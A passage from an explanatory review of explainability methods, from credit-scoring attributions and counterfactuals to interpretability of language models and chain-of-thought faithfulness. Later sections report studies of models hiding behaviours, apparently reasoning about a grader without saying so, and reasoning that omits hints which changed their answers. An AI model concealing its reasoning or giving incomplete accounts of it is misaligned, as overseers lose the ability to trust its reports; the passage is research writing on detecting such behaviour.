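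This proof does not settle what "no information" means. A model normally needs a value for every input, so the software has to replace the income with another value rather than leave it out, and the choice of replacement can reverse the sign of a contribution. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with people whose loans it approved, rather than with all applicants. The score with no information might then be 70, with 66 for income only and 41 for debt only. Income now contributes −5 and debt −30. The applicant earns more than most applicants but less than most successful ones, so the income changes from counting in the applicant's favour to counting against, although the model and the application are the same.

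Even with the comparison group fixed, the software can fill in a missing debt in two ways: from anyone in the group, or only from people who also earn £40,000. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that these give the same Shapley values in general only if the features are independent of one another. Filling in from anyone can create combinations that hardly exist, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, and the model's scores for these may mean little. Filling in from similar earners can give credit to a feature the model ignores. If the model used only debt, income would still receive a contribution, because income helps to predict debt. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the second way, but suggest assuming the features are independent to simplify the calculation, which amounts to the first.

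### A change that would have been enough

The applicant knows that debt contributed −22.5, but not how much debt to pay off or whether paying it off would be enough. A counterfactual explanation provides this information. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender who tells an applicant earning £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

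To find such a statement, they search for an altered application x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f the model and y′ the score needed. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the real application. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the altered application is close enough to the target score. The distance d adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies in the data. This form of distance tends to change a few features and leave the rest alone, which keeps the explanation short. For the applicant with £18,000 of debt, the result might be that debts of £12,000 would have led to approval.

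The lender can check this statement by running the model once on the altered application, and can give it to the applicant without revealing how the model works. The statement is faithful to the model for that one change, but many other changes might also have worked.

Wachter and colleagues want counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result next time, but these purposes can conflict. In one of their experiments, a small neural network predicted law students' grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam and race. For one black student, the nearest counterfactual with an average predicted grade changed the exam score from 28 to 33.5 and also changed the student's race. This is evidence that the prediction depended on race, and it could support a complaint, but it is useless as advice. A counterfactual that does not change race would not show that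 race was irrelevant. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses a similar formula but forbids any change to protected traits, so all its recommendations concern financial behaviour. This makes better advice but removes the evidence that the student would need for a complaint.

Even a change that is possible may not work as predicted. The search treats features as independent, but in reality they affect one another. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn more may lose the advantage of long employment. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out cause and effect because good causal models are hard to build and an applicant checking a file for errors does not need one. Karimi and colleagues reply, as summarised in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), that a counterfactual gives people a target but not a way to reach it. *Towards Realistic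 Models of Change* (2026) therefore treats explaining a refusal and recommending what to do next as separate problems.

### Testing contribution scores against the model

No single run of the model can confirm that debt contributed −22.5. Researchers have instead developed indirect tests, mostly for images, where an attribution is a saliency map.

In a deletion test, researchers remove the inputs with the highest scores first, replacing them with something neutral such as grey, and measure how quickly the model's output changes. If the attribution is faithful, the output should change faster than when they remove inputs at random. However, a photograph full of grey holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the picture is strange rather than because the removed inputs mattered. Researchers can avoid this by retraining the model on pictures with holes,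 but then they are testing a different model. Using grey also assumes that grey represents "no information", which favours attribution methods based on the same assumption.

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They compared a trained network's saliency maps with maps drawn after replacing its parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and with maps from a network trained on shuffled labels. If the maps look much the same, they cannot be showing what the network learned. Some methods failed, including guided backpropagation, whose maps mostly traced object edges whether or not the network had learned anything. Maps of simple gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel affects the output, did change when the parameters were randomised. Passing is a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the parameters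 and still be misleading.

Methods also differ in how they explain the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the features identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. Sarpong and Commey argue that each method measures something slightly different, not that most of the methods are wrong. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes an attribution also states its assumptions. Their argument defends the mathematics well, but it helps the refused applicant only if the lender decided what to measure before seeing the results.

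*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that better reporting cannot fix every problem with contribution scores. Its theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the comparison group. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

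Suppose the applicant knows only the contribution of income and wants to know whether earning a little more would raise or lower the score. Any rule for deciding has some probability of being right when the score would rise, and some probability of being right when it would fall. According to the theorem, in the worst case over the models the lender might be using, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is no more than a coin toss achieves.

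The reason is that a contribution compares the applicant with other people, whose details may be very different, and a flexible model's score can rise or fall in any pattern between them. Income can contribute +7.5 because £40,000 scores better than most incomes, even if the score peaks at £40,000 and a pay rise would reduce the score. In the proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the applicant and then change it elsewhere to give the contribution any value.

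The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to bend in this way. These include most neural networks but not linear models, where SHAP gives the right direction. The theorem also does not apply if the developers have forced the score to rise with income. Simple gradients remain reliable for small enough changes. Anyone who can run the model can also answer the applicant's question by trying a higher income, though this can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90 per cent probability, whether a fairly smooth model responds to any of ten features. Two papers from 2026, one of them by Sarpong and Commey, wrongly summarise the theorem as showing that no method can have all the desirable properties at once. For completeness and linearity that claim is also false, since SHAP has both.

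To test SHAP outside worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They checked how well different explanation methods could predict whether raising or lowering a feature, within a tenth of its range, would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the features were single pixels, which made the test unusually hard.

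The second of the 2026 papers, *The Attribution Impossibility* by Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, concerns features that carry similar information, as income and the ratio of debt to income often do. If a lender trains the same kind of model twice from different random starting points, one model may rely mainly on the first feature and the other on the second. Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can reflect each model accurately, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. Of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent showed this instability. They say their result is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes the right values for each model. They propose averaging over 25 or more models, which makes the ranking stable but leaves some features tied.

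An average over 25 models would not help the refused applicant much, because only one of them made the decision. An unstable ranking may still be perfectly faithful to that model's decision on the applicant. The instability shows that the lender could have trained an equally good model that led to refusals on different grounds, which might matter more to a regulator than to the applicant.

### Models that people can read

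Rudin thinks lenders, courts and hospitals should avoid these problems by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. If the lender's model is readable, nobody needs a second model to explain it. Rudin argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and those people cannot tell that theirs is wrong.

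An explanation that accurately predicts a black box's output may still give the wrong reasons for it. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted its own model to the tool's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the fitted model could have used race even if COMPAS did not.

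This argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual does not, and it can be exactly true. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change differs from person to person. One applicant might find it easier to pay off $1,000 of debt and another to earn more, and the lender's database does not record which.

Rudin's proposal would lead to worse predictions if readable models were much less accurate. DARPA's call for proposals included a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes, and calls the trade-off a myth for data in tables of meaningful features. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. However, COMPAS is a black box mainly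 because its makers keep it secret, so its failure to beat three rules is weak evidence about neural networks.

A better test came in 2018, when FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, held a public competition for explainable credit models. It supplied about 10,000 anonymised applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 features, and competitors had to predict whether the borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. Rudin's team described its entry in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018). The model sorts the features into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. Within each group, every feature adds or subtracts points; an external risk rating below 64, for example, adds 1.799 points, and a rating of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The model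 converts each group's points into a probability of default, then combines the ten probabilities into one. The team also constrained features such as this rating so that a better value can never raise an applicant's predicted risk.

The team later compared this model with 28 alternatives in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021). The table below shows four of the results. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid.

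| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's team's readable model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Short set of rules | 71.1% | 0.621 |

Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the first three models are effectively tied. The black boxes in the table used features that the team had already cut into steps for its own model. With the original features, XGBoost's accuracy fell to 70.9 per cent and the neural network's to 68.4. Careful data preparation therefore mattered more than the choice between a readable model and a black box, as Rudin had argued. However, the team ran the comparison itself, and someone more intent on improving the neural network might have made it more accurate.

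The set of rules shows that a trade-off can appear among readable models. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes another entry that used the same rule-learning method and had only two rules with three conditions each. Its accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with about 74 for the best model. FICO had data scientists predict each model's output after reading its explanations, and scored their accuracy and speed, which suits a model this short. But a lender often needs to rank applicants to set interest rates or credit limits, and the low AUC in the table suggests that short rules rank applicants badly.

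The best-known medical case for readable models comes from predicting which pneumonia patients would die. In the 1990s, a neural network was the most accurate of several models trained on patient records. A program that learned readable rules from the same records learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. It was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried, and doctors could find the asthma term and remove it.

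The readable model also learned the dangerous pattern, and was safer only because people could see the pattern and correct it. Rudin reports a similar advantage from work on New York's electricity grid. Different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of each other on fixed data, but interpreting the results helped people find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions considerably.

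Explainability therefore doesn't always require giving up accuracy, but in important cases it still does. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so the model has to build its own features, which people may be unable to read. The same is true of sound and of most work with language, where no readable model performs nearly as well as a large neural network. Readable models also take more expertise and computing time to build. Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least make companies report how well readable models perform. The reporting requirement seems easier to defend, since it would produce the evidence needed to decide where a ban makes sense.

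Either rule requires somebody to decide which models count as readable. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, complain that the usual standard is "we know it when we see it", which no auditor can apply. In the test they propose, the developer draws the model as a network of calculations and divides it into parts. The developer states what each part does and gives evidence for it, such as a derivation or an experiment. The developer must then do the same for how the parts combine, until the statements cover the whole model. The intended audience has to understand the statements and accept the evidence. Feature attributions can serve as evidence but do not count as explanations by themselves.

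The test is demanding because it requires an account of how the features combine. A developer can easily say what each feature does in a linear model with 10,000 features, but saying that "all 10,000 add up" explains little about the whole model. The model passes in a useful sense only if the features fall into meaningful groups, like the ten groups in the FICO entry. Merry and colleagues applied their test to PREDICT, a heart-risk model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. They wrote statements for its 12 inputs, four more for groups such as demographics and treatments, and one for the whole model.

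The test is more precise than intuition, but it still relies on an audience's judgement, and Merry and colleagues did not study whether doctors understood the PREDICT explanation. A model can also pass and still be wrong, as the pneumonia model could with a clear statement that asthma lowers the risk of death. Merry and colleagues offer the test as sufficient, not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

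They expect most densely connected neural networks to fail. Even a tiny network, with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 1 output, has 336 connections and about 10¹⁰¹ possible sets of connections to consider as parts. Nobody could search them all, but a search guided by experiments on the network may still be feasible. Researchers have tried to find meaningful parts in far larger language models this way.

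## Language models' internal mechanisms as explanations

Language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Scoring how much each token contributed to a prediction would reveal little about how the model arrived at it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look inside the network. They count a behaviour as explained when they have identified the internal computation that produces it and confirmed this by experiment. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's goal as reverse engineering the models, partly to judge whether they are fit for purpose.

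Explanations of a language model's internal mechanisms start from its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. The parameters stay fixed after training, but the activations change with the input text. After each layer, the model has a list of activations for each token. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that many of the studies below use, the list has 2,304 numbers.

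### More concepts than neurons

Trying to work out what each number, or neuron, stands for mostly fails, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) proposes a reason. A network may represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which usually involves many neurons at once. A space with 2,304 dimensions has room for only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that overlap slightly. Using overlapping directions to represent more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition.

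For example, suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts: Texas as (1, 0), rabbits as (−0.5, 0.87) and legal terms as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron reacts to all three. To read how strongly a concept is present, the network multiplies the activations by the concept's direction, number by number, and adds the results. If only Texas is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0) and the readings are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative values with zero, corrects these to 2, 0 and 0. If Texas and rabbits are both present with strength 1, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two gets a reading of about 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well when concepts seldom occur together, and most concepts are absent from most texts.

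Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that learned arrangements like this triangle, but they thought it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a concept stored this way is useful only to the extent that its value can be read back despite the interference. Some researchers connect superposition to adversarial examples.

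### Separating the concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to pull the overlapping directions apart. Its encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list h, in which most numbers are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each number that is not zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form:

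h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to make the loss small. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty scaled by λ. The entries of h are called features, although they are concepts inside the model rather than inputs like income and debt.

Suppose that an autoencoder has learned the three directions above, that λ is 0.2, and that the activations are (2, 0). Here are three possible lists h:

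| Texas, rabbits, legal terms | Rebuilt activations | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3, 1, 1 | (2, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.9, 0, 0 | (1.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The first two lists both rebuild the activations perfectly, so only the penalty makes the loss lower for the one with Texas alone. The third has the lowest loss, although its value for Texas is slightly too low. Many newer designs limit the number of active features instead of their total size, which removes the incentive to shrink their values.

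Sparsity can also distort what the features mean. An autoencoder with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" has to activate both for every pig. If it learns "mammal except pig" in place of "mammal", it activates only one. Karvonen and colleagues describe how a feature for words that start with S might respond to 95 per cent of them and fail on the rest for no apparent reason.

Training produces features without labels. Usually a language model proposes a description of each feature based on passages that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict which other passages will activate the feature. The accuracy of these predictions is the feature's automated interpretability score.

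### Changing the inside and predicting the output

A feature that is active whenever a text mentions Texas may play no part in the model's answer. Researchers test whether it does by changing the feature and seeing whether the answer changes, the kind of experiment that Woodward's account of explanation calls for. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with addition. The hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and on 30 + 47, which doesn't. They then copy the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right and they have found the right activations, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Copying from a real run ensures that the inserted values are ones the model produces.

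Circuit tracing extends this from single concepts to chains of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which Anthropic applied to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, called a transcoder, to imitate what the neurons in each layer compute. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. For one prompt, substitute these features for the neurons and add a correction for whatever they miss. Hold fixed the model's attention, which moves information between tokens.
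3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The result is a network of causes called an attribution graph.
4. Remove the less important parts. The default settings leave about a tenth of the features and other nodes, and lose about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
5. Label and group the remaining features by hand, then change them in the original model to check the predicted effects.

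In one case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a more direct path to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This last test is the most convincing, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the answer "Sacramento".

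Such successes are selective. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Haiku also seemed to plan rhymes, with features for "rabbit" active before it began the line that ended in that word. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they studied. For the rest, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or the transcoder had failed to detect it.

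The correction in step 2 makes the outputs match but doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms match. Without corrections, the largest transcoder for a smaller test model led to the same next token on only half of the test prompts. The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one token to another. The experiment's design makes some effects on intermediate features agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the final answer.

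### Comparisons with simpler methods

Case studies cannot show whether one method is better than another, so researchers have built benchmarks. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with much simpler methods in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. In the detection task, a method had to recognise passages that contained a concept. In the steering task, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction, and its fluency. The overall score penalised weakness in any of the three.

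| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of extra training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It needs labelled examples (Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept) but hardly any computation. The last two rows suggest that poor feature labels caused most of the autoencoders' trouble with detection, since using labelled examples to choose the feature nearly closed the gap. Choosing the feature this way did not improve steering.

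Jørgensen and Hansen's *Steering LLMs?* (2026) got better steering by labelling features with the tags that users gave posts in online forums. Their autoencoders came close to LoRA but trailed prompting. They add that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That advantage is fair when a user just wants a poem about baseball, but it is less relevant to an auditor who suspects that a model is hiding something.

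The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests how well methods find the parts of a model that matter for a task. In its first track, a method selects connections inside the model. The score measures how far their behaviour departs from the whole model's, across selections of different sizes, and the best possible score is 0. One task is to work out who receives the apple in a sentence about Mary and John. On this task with the small model GPT-2, random selections scored 0.75 and the best method scored 0.02. On difficult school science questions with the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.74 and 0.18.

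In the second track, methods locate a concept inside the model, such as the carry in addition. The score is the percentage of interventions after which the model answers as the hypothesis predicts. At the best layer of Llama, sparse autoencoder features scored 55 for the carry, ordinary neurons scored 58, and a method that searches for the direction that best fits the hypothesis scored 65. Even with the best method, the model didn't answer as predicted in about a third of the tests, so either it doesn't simply carry the one or the methods haven't fully located the carry. For the position of the right answer in easy science questions, the same three methods scored 67, 82 and 84. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that newer methods have since improved on both tracks.

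For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and compared them on eight measures. One measure tests whether changing a few features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Most earlier work had tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but this poorly predicted performance on the other measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse at reconstruction but scored best on five of the eight measures.

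Two of those five may be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench measures, including two that test whether removing the features for one concept leaves other concepts intact. At some settings, the scores on both fell as the autoencoder was trained, which would imply that training made it worse. Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants by more than chance variation would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers who choose between autoencoders based on small differences in these scores may often be choosing by chance.

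### Tests against random networks

Saliency maps that look the same for a trained network and a random one cannot show what the network learned, and features can be tested in the same way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They replaced the parameters of language models, which ranged in size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the randomized models. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the features of random networks got interpretability scores similar to those of trained networks.

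An untrained network with random weights still produces similar activations each time the same word appears. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it scores well. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained networks than in random ones, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the usual scores do not measure this difference.

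Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72. However, one version lets each direction rotate by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions.

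Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew which directions the designs should find. They made artificial activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, some far more common than others. All four designs they tested captured 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43 per cent. This is a serious weakness for safety, since a dangerous behaviour may well depend on a concept that the model rarely uses.

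### Looking for hidden flaws

Most of these benchmarks test concepts the researchers chose beforehand, whereas an auditor has to find problems nobody has described. *AuditBench* (2026) plants one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models, using two ways of instilling the behaviour and two levels of training to resist discovery. An AI agent then questions each model over many turns to try to identify the behaviour. Researchers can measure how much each tool helps by giving the agent different ones, some of which read activations while others only send prompts. This comes closer than the other benchmarks to DARPA's approach of judging explanations by what users can do with them, although the user here is an AI agent.

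Anthropic has used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, to assess models before release. This tool produces a description in English instead of a long list of features. One model describes some activations, another tries to rebuild the activations from the description, and researchers train the two together to reduce the error. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading in these cases, so its stated reasoning could not have revealed them.

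But the descriptions may be wrong. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains the usual objection, that the describing model could reconstruct the text the audited model was reading and paraphrase that. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises another problem, that the describing model may share the audited model's assumptions because both can start from the same base model. A describing model that recognises an exam question might mention a grader even if the audited model had not thought of one.

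Researchers can test this with models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. If several such models read the same prompt, a paraphrase of the prompt cannot show which word each model was trained to hint at. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how each model's activations differ from those of the original model, and these descriptions recovered the word for most of the models. The method worked less well on emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more widely. In that test, it outperformed a method that used only the model's outputs, but it did not outperform the best existing methods for comparing two models.

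These results show that the descriptions can carry information about a model's internal state. It is less clear whether they explain anything, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that they do not. By the standard that Lindsey and colleagues applied to the Dallas example, a description of a grader is a hypothesis until someone alters the corresponding activations and the model behaves differently.

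### What the research should aim for

The most ambitious aim is to reverse engineer models completely. Its supporters see current methods as early instruments. Lindsey and colleagues compare these methods to the microscope, whose value became clear through the discoveries people made with it. They think qualitative investigations are a better test of a method than scores.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has set the more limited goal of reliably detecting most AI model problems by 2027, according to Gülen (2025) in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Amodei argued that AI was advancing faster than people's understanding of it, and that developers needed something like an MRI scan for models. An auditor can detect problems without understanding a whole model, just as a doctor can find a tumour without a complete theory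 of the body. To judge whether Anthropic has succeeded, though, somebody would have to list the problems and say what detection rate counts as reliable. AuditBench's 14 planted behaviours are a start, but real flaws may be harder to find.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from reverse engineering. In 2025, Smith and colleagues at the laboratory reported disappointing results from applying sparse autoencoders to practical tasks. Later that year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposed that researchers work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, and measure progress on practical tasks that stand in for them. The team also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's stated reasoning, and developing new ones only when those fail.

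Neel Nanda, who leads the team, once held the more ambitious view. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, because he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the new approach with an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to know how Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. Adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods.

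Critics of the pragmatic agenda think it will stop researchers from learning how models work. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, the agenda compares research on a model's internals with methods that avoid the difficulties of studying them, so work survives because it scores well, even if it doesn't produce understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that people who make the most important breakthroughs rarely have a plan for using them. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world.

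That is a good reason to fund some open-ended research, but it applies equally to ideas that lead nowhere. The pragmatic side has the better evidence when researchers already know what they are looking for. In AxBench, a method that needed only subtraction and 144 labelled examples outperformed an autoencoder with thousands of features. Wu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that such methods require someone to name the concept in advance. Researchers can't collect examples of a flaw they haven't thought of, and finding such flaws is the main practical reason to keep developing methods that work without labels.

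## Language models' stated reasoning as explanation

Auditors can also look for unexpected flaws by reading what a language model writes about its answers. Reasoning models write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a user can ask almost any model to explain an answer afterwards. These explanations are in ordinary language and need no extra network or labelled features, but they may not give the real reasons for the answer.

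Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader. Language models write fluently about almost anything, so plausibility is weak evidence of faithfulness. The order of the text is also weak evidence, because reasoning can come before an answer without causing it, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. The model may settle on an answer as soon as it reads the question, then write reasoning that only justifies it. The model may need the extra computation it does while writing, although the words don't describe that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that human readers can't see.

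### Adding a hint

In the best-known test, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to reasoning questions, such as a pattern in where the right answers appeared in earlier examples. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but that the written reasoning did not mention them.

Young's version of the test has four steps, shown here with an invented question:

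1. Ask the question without a hint. "Which metal has the highest melting point: (A) iron, (B) tungsten, (C) platinum or (D) titanium?" The model correctly answers B.
2. Choose a wrong option at random, say C, and ask again with a hint that a Stanford chemistry professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C. If it stays with B, the hint had no visible effect and there is nothing to disclose.
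4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint and relies on it.

Suppose the model chooses tungsten on its own but switches to platinum when told that a professor favors it. Its explanation counts as faithful if the model writes that tungsten seems right but an expert says platinum. It counts as unfaithful if the model writes that laboratories use platinum crucibles because they withstand great heat. The second explanation is plausible, and its claim about crucibles is true, but it leaves out the professor's opinion, which changed the model's answer.

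Anthropic researchers published the most influential study of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a longer explanation is not necessarily more honest.

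Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions and similar hints. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7 per cent of these. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with their size. The type of hint also mattered:

| What the hint claims | Share of influenced cases that acknowledge it |
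|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The exact percentages are unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging was more generous, and the model may have changed. A second automatic method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 per cent overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 per cent. Still, both studies found many cases in which a hint changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention it, so the reasoning is not a full causal account. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites supporting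 evidence from work in which activations from before the first word of reasoning predicted hint use as well as a language model that read all the reasoning.

People who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases from 12 such models in which a hint influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint but the answer shown to the user did not, and in 11.8 per cent neither did.

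### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text cannot list everything that influenced a large network, so it may describe part of the process accurately and omit the hint. They tested this mainly on three small models.

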